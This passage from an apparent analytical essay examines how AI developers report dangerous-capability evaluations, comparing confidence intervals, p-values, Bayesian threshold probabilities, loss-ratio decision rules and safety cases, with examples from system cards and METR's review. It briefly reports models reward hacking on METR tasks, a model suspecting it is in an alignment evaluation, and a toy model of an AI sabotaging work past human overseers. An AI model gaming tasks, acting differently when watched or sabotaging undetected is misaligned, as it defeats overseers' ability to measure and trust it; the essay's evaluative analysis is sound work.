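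The Bayesian version is certainly easier to read, but the comparison isn't quite fair, because Harrell gives incorrect and confusing versions only for the frequentist result, and Bayesian results can be stated badly too. Harrell's own shorter alternative, that blood pressure is "probably (0.985) reduced", leaves out the prior. A board member repeating the result to a colleague would very likely leave it out as well.

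Readers may also not be told which prior was used. Of the 73 published papers that Wong and colleagues examined, 27 didn't report the prior for the size of the effect, although the Bayes factor depends on it. If specialists omit the prior when writing for other specialists, an executive summary is unlikely to include it. In the running example, readers would then not know that someone who expected a strong model, and so used the Beta(4, 6) prior, would get 7.5% instead of 1.6%.

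The number depends on other assumptions besides the prior. A reader who hears "there is a 1.6% probability that the model is over the threshold" may mistakenly take it as an overall judgement that allows for the model's performance on related tasks, weak elicitation of its abilities and a badly chosen test.

Readers could also mistake the probability for a frequency of harm. Efthimiou and colleagues warn that patients may hear "a 97% probability that the drug works better on average" as a 97% chance that it will help them. The equivalent error here is to think that the model succeeds at 1.6% of dangerous tasks. Its estimated success rate is 9.6% (the posterior mean), so this reader would underestimate the model's ability by a factor of six. A report can make this mistake less likely by giving the estimated success rate in the same sentence as the threshold probability.

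### Words and numbers in climate and intelligence reports

Climate scientists and intelligence analysts have long reported probabilities to officials, often in words. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) assigns a range to each of its terms, so that "likely" means a probability of at least 66%. US intelligence agencies follow Intelligence Community Directive 203, in which "likely" means 55% to 80%. The table applies both scales to threshold probabilities from the running example and from the more worrying result of 9 in 50.

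| Result and prior | Threshold probability | IPCC term | US intelligence term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 of 50, uniform | 1.6% | very unlikely (0–10%) | almost no chance (1–5%) |
| 4 of 50, Beta(4, 6) | 7.5% | very unlikely (0–10%) | very unlikely (5–20%) |
| 9 of 50, uniform | 42% | about as likely as not (33–66%) | unlikely (20–45%) |
| 9 of 50, Beta(4, 6) | 60% | about as likely as not (33–66%) | likely (55–80%) |

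After 9 successes in 50, the probability that the model is over the threshold is 42%. A developer could truthfully call this "unlikely" on one scale and "about as likely as not" on the other. An executive who saw only the word "unlikely" might approve a release that they would refuse if they saw the 42% figure.

Publishing a scale doesn't ensure that readers follow it. In a 2014 study covering 24 countries, David Budescu and colleagues asked members of the public what probabilities they thought sentences from IPCC reports conveyed. People's answers for phrases such as "very likely" and "very unlikely" were closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. They came closer to the official meanings when the sentence gave the numerical range next to the phrase. An AI report that uses such phrases should therefore print the range each time and not rely on a key at the back.

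The IPCC also rates confidence on a separate scale, from very low to very high, based on the quality of the evidence and how far experts agree. AI developers could use a similar scale for conditions that a threshold probability leaves out. If the testers had made little effort to bring out the model's best performance, the report could give the probability as 1.6% and add that confidence in the test was low. The two scales are easy to confuse, and Directive 203 forbids analysts from putting a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. The word "confidence" would be even more confusing in an AI report that also contained confidence intervals, so "quality of evidence" might be a better label.

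*The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles et al., 2020) tested whether admitting uncertainty reduces readers' trust, in five experiments with 5,780 participants, including readers of the BBC News website. People noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the numbers and in the source fell only slightly, and mostly when the message expressed the uncertainty in words instead of a numerical range. The experiments were about public facts such as migration figures, and readers may react differently to a company reporting on the safety of its own product. Still, the results give developers little reason to leave out an interval for fear of losing readers' trust.

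### Wordings for 4 successes in 50

The table gives a sentence for each style of report and a mistake that a reader could still make.

| Style | Wording | Possible mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence interval | The model solved 4 of 50 tasks (8%). Success rates from 2.2% to 19.2% are compatible with this result (95% confidence interval). | Expecting 95% of repeat tests to give a score in this range |
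| P-value | A model with a true success rate of 20% would do this badly or worse in only 1.8% of such tests. | Thinking that there is a 1.8% chance that the model is at the threshold |
| Threshold probability | We estimate that the model can solve about 10% of such tasks. The probability that it can solve more than 20% is 1.6% if we began with no view of its ability, and 7.5% if we expected a strong model. | Repeating the 1.6% without the condition |
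| Counts | Of every 1,000 models with this result, about 16 would have a true success rate above 20%, if success rates in general were spread evenly from 0 to 100%. | Thinking that the developer has tested 1,000 models |
| Likelihood ratio | This result is 14 times as probable for a model that can solve 10% of such tasks as for one that can solve 20%. | Taking 14 to 1 as the odds that the model is safe |

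In the third wording, "no view of its ability" loosely describes the uniform prior, but a more exact phrase would be harder to follow. Before publishing any of these sentences, a developer could ask a few people outside the testing team to explain it in their own words, which would quickly reveal the worst misunderstandings.

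## Whether crossing a capability threshold can be given a probability

The last premise in the case for threshold probabilities is that the threshold is definite enough for crossing it to have a probability. Outside the running example, "the model has crossed the threshold" could mean any of the following.

- The model's long-run success rate on the tasks in the test is above 20%.
- Its success rate on all tasks of that kind is above 20%.
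- It could materially help someone to cause a catastrophe.

The 1.6% in the running example is the probability that the success rate on all tasks of that kind is above 20%. It is not the probability of a catastrophe, which is what executives and regulators mostly want to know.

### Tasks inside and outside the test

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report for NIST, distinguishes benchmark accuracy from generalised accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is a model's success rate on the fixed set of questions in a test, and generalised accuracy is its success rate on all the questions that could have been in the test.

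Suppose the developer in the running example lets the model try each of the 50 tasks ten times. The model solves the same four tasks every time and fails the other 46 every time. The developer can now be nearly certain that the success rate on these 50 tasks is close to 8%. But the developer learns almost nothing from the 450 extra attempts about tasks outside the test, so the probability that the rate across the whole pool exceeds 20% is still about 1.6%. If the model had instead succeeded in about 8% of its attempts at every task, the tasks would be nearly interchangeable, and the developer would know both rates to within about 2.5 percentage points.

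Write B for the variance of the success rates between tasks and W for the average variance between attempts at the same task. With n tasks and k attempts at each, the variance of the score as an estimate of generalised accuracy is

B/n + W/(nk)

Extra attempts reduce only the part that contains W. An interval for benchmark accuracy needs only that part, because the tasks are fixed.

Keller and colleagues tested 22 models on three benchmarks, covering graduate-level science (GPQA-Diamond), reasoning (BIG-Bench Hard) and general knowledge in many languages (Global-MMLU Lite). NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the work, compares the intervals for GPQA-Diamond. The usual calculation divides the standard deviation of the question scores by √n. The resulting intervals were much too wide for benchmark accuracy because they include uncertainty from the choice of questions. They were valid for generalised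 accuracy, but running each question several times made them narrower. A generalised linear mixed model, which estimates an ability for each AI model and a difficulty for each question, made them narrower still but requires more assumptions.

Intervals for generalised accuracy were wider than valid intervals for benchmark accuracy, so two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalised accuracy. A developer could then truthfully report that a new model had beaten an old one on the test, without good evidence that it was better at the kind of question the test contains.

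The balance between B and W can differ even between tests with similar scores. A group of models averaged about 83% both on word problems about simple tables and on judging whether arguments were logically valid. NIST found that the models were more consistent across attempts on the table problems, but their scores varied more from one problem to another. Extra attempts would therefore help more with the logic questions, while extra questions would help more with the table problems.

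Generalised accuracy also requires a larger collection from which the questions could have come. In the running example, this collection is assumed to exist. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, GPQA-Diamond consists of 198 questions that two experts answered correctly and most non-experts got wrong. Nobody has a list of all the questions that would have passed this filter, so what counts as "questions like these" is partly a matter of opinion.

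Testing can't establish some claims about a whole family of tasks. *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests* (Wu, Sima and Szpankowski) proves that a limited number of tests can support a claim about average performance across several environments, and that the number needed depends on how much the environments differ. But testers who see only inputs and outputs generally can't establish that a system follows a rule in every case, even for simple logical circuits. A circuit with 100 yes-or-no inputs has about 10³⁰ possible input combinations, and it could break the rule on just one of them. A developer can therefore calculate a probability that a model's harm rate is below 1 in 1,000, but needs another kind of evidence to claim that the model never does harm.

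### From scores to a verdict

Developers' safety policies rarely define capability thresholds as success rates. One of Anthropic's thresholds, AI R&D-4, is the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. Anthropic also set numerical thresholds on automated tests to help it judge whether a model was below that level, and the table lists four of them.

| Test | Anthropic's threshold | Claude Opus 4.6 |
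|---|---|---|
| Small AI research projects (weighted score) | 0.6 | 0.612 |
| Speeding up low-level code | 100 times | 190 times, or 427 with experimental tools |
| Speeding up the training of a small language model | 4 times | 34 times |
| Writing a compiler for an unfamiliar language (complex cases) | 90% | 66% |

The model passed most of its thresholds, so the tests could no longer show that it was below AI R&D-4. Anthropic still concluded that it was, mainly because of a survey of 16 of its technical staff. Anthropic asked them whether there was a more than 50% chance that, within three months, better tools could turn the model into a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher. Eleven people answered that this was unlikely, three that it was likely, and two that the model could already do the job.

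Anthropic then contacted the five who had given the more worrying answers. It reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. The published result was that none of the 16 believed the model could replace an entry-level researcher. Anthropic hadn't decided beforehand how many positive answers would count against the model.

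METR examined the same survey in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), which covers a later Anthropic report. METR's main objection was that the lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as a probability below 50%. If all 16 people had thought the probability was 40%, the result would still have been 0 out of 16. METR recommended adding an option such as "below 1%" or letting people give any percentage.

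METR also criticised Anthropic for following up only with people whose answers implied a higher risk, and learned that one of the five had never directly given a new answer. It judged the evidence in Anthropic's report inadequate. It agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from this model automating research was very low, but only because of other evidence, such as METR's own tests and several months of public use.

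Neither kind of statistics would fix the survey's flaws. The exact 95% upper bound for 0 in 16 is 17%, but it applies to the share of similar staff who would say yes, not to the probability that the model could do the job. Colleagues who use the same model at the same company could all make the same mistake. Anthropic did describe the case as a "gray zone", and it prepared the sabotage risk report that its policy would have required if the model had crossed the threshold.

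For biological weapons, Anthropic's evidence included a trial in which experts with PhDs wrote protocols for reconstructing a virus. With help from Opus 4.6, they made an average of 6.6 critical errors out of a possible 18. An average below 1.8 would have been a warning sign. Anthropic had set this limit at 4.5 in earlier rounds, but lowered it after consulting experts about which protocols would work in practice. The Opus 4.6 average was above both limits, but a future model that averaged three errors would fall below the old limit and not the new one. A posterior for the average number of errors couldn't show which limit was right.

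Anthropic wrote that its best estimates of how these results translate into real-world help come from a probabilistic model, yet it states its verdicts in words. It called the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 "very low but not negligible". It judged that a later model, Mythos 5, had not reached the threshold for help with novel chemical and biological weapons, but called this judgement much less clear than for previous models. It reached the same verdict on Mythos 5.1 "with some uncertainty". Readers can't tell from this wording whether Anthropic was more or less certain about Mythos 5.1 than about Mythos 5.

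### "Cannot rule out"

On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra, a model still in development, had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity in its safety policy. A model is at that level if, without human help, it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI tightened security around Astra, paused internal work that didn't meet the new requirements, and monitored the model's actions during training and testing.

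By September 1, OpenAI had decided that Astra met the threshold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra got a perfect score on a benchmark of known software flaws. Because the model might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built another test from 20 more recent ones, and Astra did much better on it than its predecessor. In expert-led assessments, Astra also found previously unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and turned them into working attacks.

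Neither announcement gave a probability. "Cannot rule out" is true whether the probability is 5% or 70%, so outsiders learned little about how worried OpenAI was in August. But the phrase is reasonable as a rule for action. It means treating a model as dangerous until evidence shows otherwise, like a test whose null hypothesis is "dangerous", and OpenAI didn't need an exact probability to decide on tighter security.

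The September verdict also shows that establishing a capability is much easier than excluding one. One working attack on a hardened browser proves that the model can produce one, but if the model fails a hundred times, the testers may just have stopped too soon. Even so, somebody had to judge that the results were enough to count as "many" under the definition.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives 95% confidence intervals for how often the model refused a fixed set of adversarial prompts, while it states the verdict on critical cyber capability in words. A refusal rate on known prompts is easy to give an interval for, but it matters much less to a board than the verdict does.

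### Complaints about missing reasoning

Stein-Perlman (2025), in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, argues that developers publish scores and a reassuring conclusion without explaining how they got from one to the other. OpenAI's o3 matched or beat human experts on three of four biology tests, which seems to suggest danger, but OpenAI didn't explain why it concluded otherwise. Google DeepMind gave results for Gemini 2.5 Pro on six multiple-choice tests without comparing them with human scores. Anthropic had thresholds for many of its tests, but mostly didn't explain what they meant or which ones the decision depended on. Reed and colleagues similarly found that none of the three developers stated what would have changed its conclusion.

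Developers have since accepted part of this criticism. Anthropic's account of Opus 4.6 explains which evidence the research verdict depended on and reports the five awkward answers to its survey. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) asks outside evaluators to state exactly what claim a test supports and what evidence shows the result is valid. It doesn't ask them for the probability that the claim is true.

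Some omissions are due to secrecy rather than carelessness. The US Department of Energy tests Anthropic's models for nuclear risks and, to protect secrets, shares only general results and guidance with the company. Outsiders can't check the reasoning behind these results, whichever statistics the developer uses.

### Defining the harm

A model that does well on dangerous tasks may still be little help to someone trying to cause harm. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, describes a study in which non-experts with an AI model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. If 10% of the internet group had succeeded, that would mean about 34% in the AI group. But a laboratory trial with 153 participants found that AI had no significant effect on whether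 they completed a series of practical steps. This suggests that success at writing a protocol is a poor proxy for success in the laboratory, though the trial doesn't rule out an effect and used models from mid-2025.

How much a model helps also depends on who is using it. A state laboratory already has equipment, materials and trained staff, so it may need only good advice. A novice given the same advice would still need everything else. CSIS therefore wants evaluators to specify the harmful outcome, the actor, what that actor already has, and which obstacle the model removes. The claim "The model could materially help someone cause a catastrophe" is too vague to have a clear probability. A more specific claim, such as "With this model, a graduate biologist with a basic laboratory would be at least twice as likely to succeed within a year", comes much closer to having one, although no ethical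 experiment could measure it directly.

A developer can also start from the harm and work back to the test. Duvenaud (2024), in *Connecting Capability Evals to Danger Thresholds*, describes a team at Anthropic that struggled to set limits for separate skills, such as hacking, planning and deception, because nobody could defend a particular combination as the danger point. The team turned to testing sabotage in fairly realistic settings, with a human overseer looking for anything suspicious. It measured the outcomes of single interactions, simulated a year of use with hundreds of thousands of interactions, and worked backwards to the limits.

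As a much simpler case, suppose a model could do serious damage only by sabotaging ten pieces of work without being caught, and overseers catch each attempt with probability d. Its chance of success is (1 − d)¹⁰. A developer who wants this to be at most 1% needs d to be at least 1 − 0.01^(1/10), or about 37%. The developer could then stage 200 acts of sabotage and calculate a posterior probability that the overseers meet this definite threshold. The result depends on the assumptions that serious damage takes ten acts and that the overseers are no worse at catching the tenth than the first. Duvenaud conceded that the team's tests were still toy versions of the real problem.

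### When the test may be wrong

Confidence intervals and posteriors are both calculated for a particular test setup, but a model's score can depend heavily on the harness, the software that gives it tools, keeps track of its work and lets it retry. OpenAI cites tests by the UK AI Security Institute in which raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens, the units of text a model processes, improved performance on simulated cyberattacks by up to 59%. Scores were still rising at the largest budget, so they were a lower limit on what the model could do. Stein-Perlman describes a set of cybersecurity tests on which the score of Meta's model rose from 5% to 100% when other researchers prompted and equipped it better.

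Whether a model crosses a threshold also depends on how many attempts it gets at each task. Google DeepMind's score on one test of AI research rose from about 0.15 to about 0.72 when it recalculated the result to allow several attempts. In the running example, a model with an 8% chance of success on each independent attempt at any task would solve about 34% of tasks within five attempts, which would take it from well below the 20% threshold to well above it. A report therefore has to state how many attempts θ allows.

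Other faults make a model look more capable than it is. METR first estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 at about 13 hours. Reviewers then found that some of its successes came from reward hacking, which means exploiting a flaw in the task or the scoring instead of doing the work. Removing those successes cut the estimate to about 6 hours. Models may also have seen the answers in training. Some tasks are impossible because a file is missing or the official answer is wrong. Models that suspect they are being tested may also behave differently. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, December 2026) found that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases.

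A Bayesian can include such doubts by giving them a probability. Suppose the developer in the running example thinks there is a 10% chance that the test is invalid, and that in that case the model is as likely as not to be over the threshold. The overall probability is then

0.9 × 1.6% + 0.1 × 50% = 1.4% + 5% = 6.4%

More than three-quarters of the total comes from doubt about whether the test is valid. Running ten times as many tasks, with the same 8% score, would make the 1.4% negligible but leave the 5% unchanged. Halving the chance that the test is invalid would reduce the total further, to 4%. A developer with money for one more study should therefore spend it on better elicitation instead of more tasks. The confidence interval and the p-value do not account for this doubt, so a frequentist report would have to discuss it separately.

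The 10% must be the chance that the test is invalid *given the score*, and a low score may itself be a reason to suspect the test. Suppose that 10% was instead the developer's estimate before the test. If the test is valid, the uniform prior makes every result from 0 to 50 successes equally likely, so four successes had a 2% chance. If the test is invalid, it would hold the score down, say to between 0 and 10 with each result equally likely, so four successes had a 9% chance. By Bayes' theorem, the chance that the test is invalid rises from 10% to 34%, and the overall probability of being over the threshold rises to 18%.

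These inputs are guesses, and a reader could reasonably choose others. But the 1.6% also depends on a guess, namely that the chance of an invalid test is zero.

### Confidence in an argument with many parts

Engineers who certify aircraft or railway signals often write a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) tried to put a probability on part of such an argument about AI-assisted cyberattacks. The claim was that a developer could detect a new kind of attack and take its model offline within seven days. The developer would have to notice the attack within one day, revise the safety case within the next five, and shut the model down within one more.

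Each of these steps needed evidence and an assumption linking that evidence to the claim, and a further assumption joined the steps together, which makes seven parts. One way to combine them is to multiply their probabilities, which assumes that they are independent. The other is to add up the doubts about each part and subtract the total from one. If every part has the same probability p, reaching 95% confidence in the claim requires

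p⁷ = 0.95, so p = 99.3%

or

1 − 7(1 − p) = 0.95, so p = 99.3%

If each of the seven parts had 90% confidence, multiplying them would give only 48% confidence in the claim, and adding up the doubts would leave 30%. Barrett and colleagues think 99.3% confidence would be extremely hard to justify for any of the parts, and a full safety case has many more than seven.

They treat independence as an assumption of both methods, but only multiplication requires it. Adding the doubts gives a valid lower limit however the steps are related. If the same team and budget supported all three steps, they might succeed or fail together, and the true probability could be well above the product.

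Both methods also penalise thoroughness, because a developer who notices another assumption and adds it to the argument gets a lower probability than one who overlooks it. Barrett and colleagues conclude that these probabilities are useful for comparing arguments or estimating how much a new piece of evidence would help, but should not be trusted as measures of overall safety. They leave open whether arguments with several independent lines of support for the same claim would do better.

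They advise using pictures where possible to inform executives, with a short explanation in words. The main picture would show the numerical confidence alongside ratings for the quality of the evidence, the quality of the argument and the extent of expert agreement. Expert agreement should count as high only if people with different incentives, such as regulators, have reviewed the case. An executive who saw strong ratings beside a low probability would have good reason to ask why.

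They also recommend defining terms such as "unacceptable risk" in numbers of lives or dollars, and describing a risk as a 10% chance of harm instead of a 90% chance of no harm, because the positive wording can encourage people to take risks. A graph showing the probability of different amounts of damage would be better still, but they admit that their analysis couldn't produce one. Developers should test these displays on their intended readers, and the displays' designers should not run the tests.

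### One probability or a range

The case for asking experts for an overall probability is that somebody will act on such a judgement anyway. An executive who approves a release has decided that the chance of disaster is low enough, and others can challenge that judgement more easily if it is stated as a number. In the Anthropic survey, percentages would have distinguished staff who thought replacement almost impossible from those who thought it nearly as likely as not. Outsiders can also check probabilities against outcomes. If OpenAI had published a probability on August 7 that it would find Astra to be at the Critical level, readers could have compared it with the verdict 25 days later, although OpenAI would have reached that verdict itself.

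Critics can answer that such numbers look more exact than they are. A reader may think somebody measured the 6.4%, when it rests mostly on a guess that the test had a 10% chance of being invalid. METR's experience with trials of AI's effect on programmers' productivity made it doubt that staff are well calibrated about how AI affects their work. Forecasts about catastrophes can hardly be checked against outcomes. If a developer adds safeguards and no disaster happens, nobody finds out whether the model could have helped to cause one without them.

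Barrett and colleagues used a version of the Delphi method, in which experts give separate estimates and revise them after seeing one another's reasons, to try to make such estimates more consistent. They used language models in place of the experts, partly because they had no access to real ones. Other people can repeat this procedure, which is an advantage over an informal conversation among colleagues. But models trained on similar data may make the same mistakes, so repeating the procedure may repeat those mistakes.

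Words don't remove the false precision so much as hide the disagreement. A better remedy is an imprecise probability, which is a range of probabilities instead of a single one. Suppose the developer's advisers agree only that the chance of an invalid test is between 5% and 20%, and that the chance of being over the threshold in that case is between 20% and 80%. The overall probability then lies between

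0.95 × 1.6% + 0.05 × 20% = 2.5%

and

0.80 × 1.6% + 0.20 × 80% = 17%

This is not a credible interval. No probability attaches to the range itself, which contains every answer that the advisers consider reasonable.

Dempster-Shafer theory, which Barrett and colleagues mention as a more flexible way to combine evidence, goes further by leaving some of the probability unassigned. If the developer sees a 10% chance that the test is invalid, and has no view about whether the model would be over the threshold in that case, it would assign 1.4% to "over the threshold", 88.6% to "not over it" and 10% to neither. The probability of being over the threshold is then between 1.4% and 11.4%. A board can see from this that the 10% represents ignorance rather than evidence of danger or safety. Barrett and colleagues caution that earlier studies found faults in how people had applied such methods.

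Ranges also have drawbacks. Their endpoints are still judgements, and a critic could ask why the upper limit on the probability that a test is invalid is 20% and not 25%. If the range includes the highest risk a board will accept, the board still has to decide what to do. A developer could also make the range so wide that no later finding could show it to be wrong.

For the third kind of claim in real policies, about help with a catastrophe, giving a range is still more honest than giving a single figure, provided the developer labels it as a judgement and explains each endpoint. The developer can report the 1.6% alongside it as a calculated probability about the tasks. A regulator who finds the range too wide can ask which further evidence would narrow it most. In this example, more tasks would hardly help, because the upper end would stay at 16% or more even if the developer became certain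 that, given a valid test, the model is below the threshold.

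## Setting the cut-off for a decision

The argument for threshold probabilities begins with the premise that decision-makers need to know how probable it is that the model has crossed the threshold. The best support for this premise is a short calculation. Call that probability P, and count the cost of needlessly holding back a safe model as 1. Releasing an unsafe model then costs L, the loss ratio. An executive who releases the model has an expected loss of P × L, while one who holds it back has an expected loss of 1 − P. Release is the better choice only if

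P × L < 1 − P, or P < 1/(1 + L)

An executive who thinks releasing an unsafe model is 19 times as bad as holding back a safe one therefore has a cut-off of 1/20, or 5%. After 4 successes in 50, the uniform prior gives a posterior probability of 1.6%, so the model in the running example passes. The Beta(4, 6) prior of someone who expected a strong model gives 7.5%, so the model fails. If L is 99, the cut-off is 1% and the model fails with either prior.

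Few executives could name an exact L, but they can use the formula in reverse to find the value below which L must fall to justify release. Judging whether L is below that limit is easier than defending a particular number. Release is justified at a probability of 1.6% if L is below about 62, and at 7.5% only if L is below about 12.

*When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026) derives the same rule for deciding whether a donated kidney should stay in the normal sequence of offers to patients. Kaur's *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* states the rule in terms of odds, requiring the likelihood ratio in favour of safety to be at least L times the prior odds that the model is unsafe. If L is 100 and the prior odds are even, the developer needs a likelihood ratio of at least 100, which takes thousands of clean prompts for a harm that occurs once in 1,000.

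P has to be the overall probability that the model is unsafe, accounting for any doubt about the test's validity. In the earlier example, a 10% chance that the test was invalid raised this probability from 1.6% to 6.4%. When L is 19, that doubt alone changes the decision from release to hold.

The rule also treats a model barely over the threshold as just as bad as one far over it. Both 4 successes in 50 and 173 in 1,000 give a threshold probability of about 1.6%. But if the model is over the threshold, it exceeds it by an average of 2.3 percentage points in the first case and only about 0.4 in the second. An executive who thinks harm grows with the success rate needs the whole posterior, not just P.

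Executives can often run more tests as well. Someone with the Beta(4, 6) prior could ask for another 50 tasks, and 7 or fewer successes would bring the probability below 5%. The extra test is worth running if it costs little compared with a wrong decision.

### Rules judged by their long-run errors

Neyman and Pearson gave a frequentist answer to the premise in *On the Problem of the most Efficient Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1933). They argued that no test based on probability can by itself provide valuable evidence that a particular hypothesis is true or false, and proposed looking instead for rules of behaviour that ensure "in the long run of experience, we shall not be too often wrong".

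Losses still matter in their theory. They recall Laplace's problem of how many judges' votes a court should require to convict a prisoner. The answer depends on whether the punishment is death or a fine, and on how dangerous released criminals are. They write that mathematics can show how to control the two kinds of error, but the investigator must decide how to balance them.

In the running example, both approaches lead to the same kind of rule, which clears the model if it solves no more than some number of the 50 tasks. The table gives this cut-off for three loss ratios, along with the error rates used in Neyman and Pearson's approach.

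| L | Cut-off for P | Most successes allowed, uniform prior | Model at 20% passes | Model at 8% passes | Most successes allowed, Beta(4, 6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 20% | 7 | 19% | 96% | 5 |
| 19 | 5% | 5 | 4.8% | 79% | 3 |
| 99 | 1% | 3 | 0.6% | 43% | 1 |

The middle row, with the uniform prior, is the same rule as the 5% significance test from earlier. A regulator who adopts that test without thinking about losses therefore makes the same decisions as someone with a uniform prior and an L between about 10 and 23, or someone with the Beta(4, 6) prior and an L between about 3 and 6.

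A regulator can apply such a rule without giving any model a probability, but choosing a good rule requires at least a rough estimate of how many unsafe models developers will submit, and that estimate is a prior. Suppose that 40 of the 200 reports in a year are about models at the threshold, which count as unsafe, and the other 160 are about safe models with a success rate of 8%. With L at 19, the regulator minimises the total loss by allowing up to 5 successes. If 160 of the models are at the threshold and only 40 are safe, the best limit is 2.

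The same information connects an error rate to a posterior probability. If a share π of the models are unsafe, and the rule wrongly clears at most a share α of those, then the share of cleared models that are unsafe is at most

απ / (απ + power × (1 − π))

where power is the share of safe models that the rule clears. *When Should an AI Workflow Release?* (2026) uses this reasoning for AI systems that generate an answer, check it and decide whether to release it. With α at 4.8% and power at 79%, at most 1.5% of the cleared models are unsafe if π is 20%, but the limit rises to about 20% if π is 80%.

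Frequentists disagree about whether a test is only a rule for action. In *Frequentist Probability and Frequentist Statistics*, Neyman (1977) still described the aim as finding rules for adjusting our actions to what we observe. In *Did Pearson Reject the Neyman-Pearson Philosophy of Statistics?*, Mayo (1992) presents evidence that Pearson rejected this view and wanted tests to help researchers learn what had caused their results.

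The premise is therefore strongest for an executive or board deciding about one model, because they can't compare the two losses without some value for P. It is weaker for a regulator who decides many cases and can reasonably commit to a rule and publish its error rates.

### Who sets the loss ratio

Neyman and Pearson left it to the investigator to decide how to balance false positives against false negatives. When the investigator is an AI developer, it bears most of the loss from a delay but only part of the loss from a disaster.

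Suppose a delay would cost the developer $10 million, and releasing an unsafe model has a 10% chance of causing $10 billion of damage. The expected damage is $1 billion, so L is 100 and the cut-off is 1%. If the developer could be made to pay at most $500 million, its own expected loss is $50 million, so its L is 5 and its cut-off is 17%. In the running example, P is between 1% and 17% under either prior, so a developer that is honest about P but counts only its own losses would release the model when everyone else would be better off if it didn't.

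This is a good reason for a regulator or legislature to set L, or at least a minimum for it. Laws in California and New York already define catastrophic risks as those that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage, according to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026). These definitions specify the size of the harm, but L also depends on how likely an unsafe model is to cause it and on how much is lost through a delay.

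Anterola and colleagues would base thresholds for misuse on expected harm. For each type of attack, they multiply the number of attempts per year by the chance of success and the harm per success, then subtract the harm expected without AI. They object that companies have set thresholds ad hoc, with little justification. They acknowledge that their figures for cyberattacks are illustrative assumptions, and they found too little evidence to propose a number for biological weapons. Any L for a biological threshold would depend on the same missing evidence.

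They also scale the harm by how the developer releases the model, since users can copy and modify open weights. If L is 19 for public access through the developer's servers, and open weights would quadruple the harm, L becomes 76 and the cut-off falls to 1.3%. The 1.6% in the running example would then be low enough for public access but not for open weights. If restricting access to vetted users halved the harm, the cut-off would rise to 9.5%, and even the 7.5% would be low enough. These figures assume that the loss from holding the model back stays the same.

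Anterola and colleagues stress that their calculation helps set a threshold and is not a decision about whether to release a model. A company could also publish its decision for a range of loss ratios. The kidney study reports results for seven ratios chosen in advance, from 0.1 to 9.

### The evaluator's part in the decision

An evaluator who writes "the model is safe" must already have decided how much doubt is acceptable, which depends on how bad a mistake would be. The philosopher Richard Rudner made this point about scientific advice in general. The usual reply is that advisers should report probabilities and leave the rest to others. An evaluator seems to do this by reporting P if somebody else sets L.

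In *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, Steele defends Rudner's conclusion against such replies, arguing that advisers can't, for practical reasons, avoid value judgements when they communicate results. An AI evaluator, for example, has to choose a prior and decide whether to treat related tasks as independent and how much doubt about elicitation to include. An evaluator who is unsure may well choose the more cautious option because a mistake would be serious.

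This caution can do harm if the board then adds its own, because the seriousness of a mistake is counted twice. An evaluator who believes in the uniform prior but switches to Beta(4, 6) to be careful will report 7.5% instead of 1.6%. A board with L at 19 would then hold the model back, although it would have released it given the evaluator's real opinion.

Language models may make the same error. *When Policies Change Probabilities* (2026) compares two sets of probabilities from four AI code reviewers, one given when the prompt stated equal costs for both kinds of mistake and the other when it stated a cost ratio of ten to one. At the ten-to-one cut-off, all four reviewers' decisions were worse with the probabilities given under ten-to-one costs than with those given under equal costs. The equal-cost probabilities weren't very useful either. With them, the reviewers accepted at most 2.25%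 of the code, and the one that accepted none had the lowest loss.

Evaluators can't remove every value judgement, but they can avoid this one by estimating P as accurately as possible before they learn L. They should also report which choices they made out of caution, so that the board can undo them.

### The FDA's draft guidance on Bayesian trials

The closest regulatory precedent comes from medicine. On January 12, 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published a draft of *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products*, its guidance for companies that want to base a trial's main conclusion on a posterior. No final version had appeared by early December, and FDA guidance isn't binding even when final.

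The central criterion is

Pr(d > a) > c

where d is the size of the treatment's effect, a is the smallest effect that would count as a benefit, and c is the probability that the company must reach. For a dangerous capability the inequality inside the brackets is reversed, so the developer would have to show that Pr(θ < 20%) > c. The FDA describes three ways to choose a and c.

To match a Type I error rate, the company sets a to zero if it wants to show that the drug is better than the alternative. It then adjusts c until a useless drug would succeed in at most 2.5% of trials. For complicated designs, it finds c by simulation.

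If the prior accurately summarises what people knew before the trial, a posterior probability of 98% that the drug works means a 2% probability that it doesn't. The company and the FDA then ask whether 2% is low enough for this disease and this drug.

The company can choose *a* so that the drug's benefit outweighs its risks, and choose the criterion *c* that minimises the expected loss from approving an ineffective drug or rejecting an effective one. With the two losses used here, *c* = *L*/(1 + *L*), which is the loss-ratio rule again.

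The next table applies all three to 4 successes in 50, with a threshold of 20%.

| Basis for c | Value of c | Uniform prior (98.4% below threshold) | Beta(4, 6) prior (92.5% below threshold) |
|---|---|---|---|
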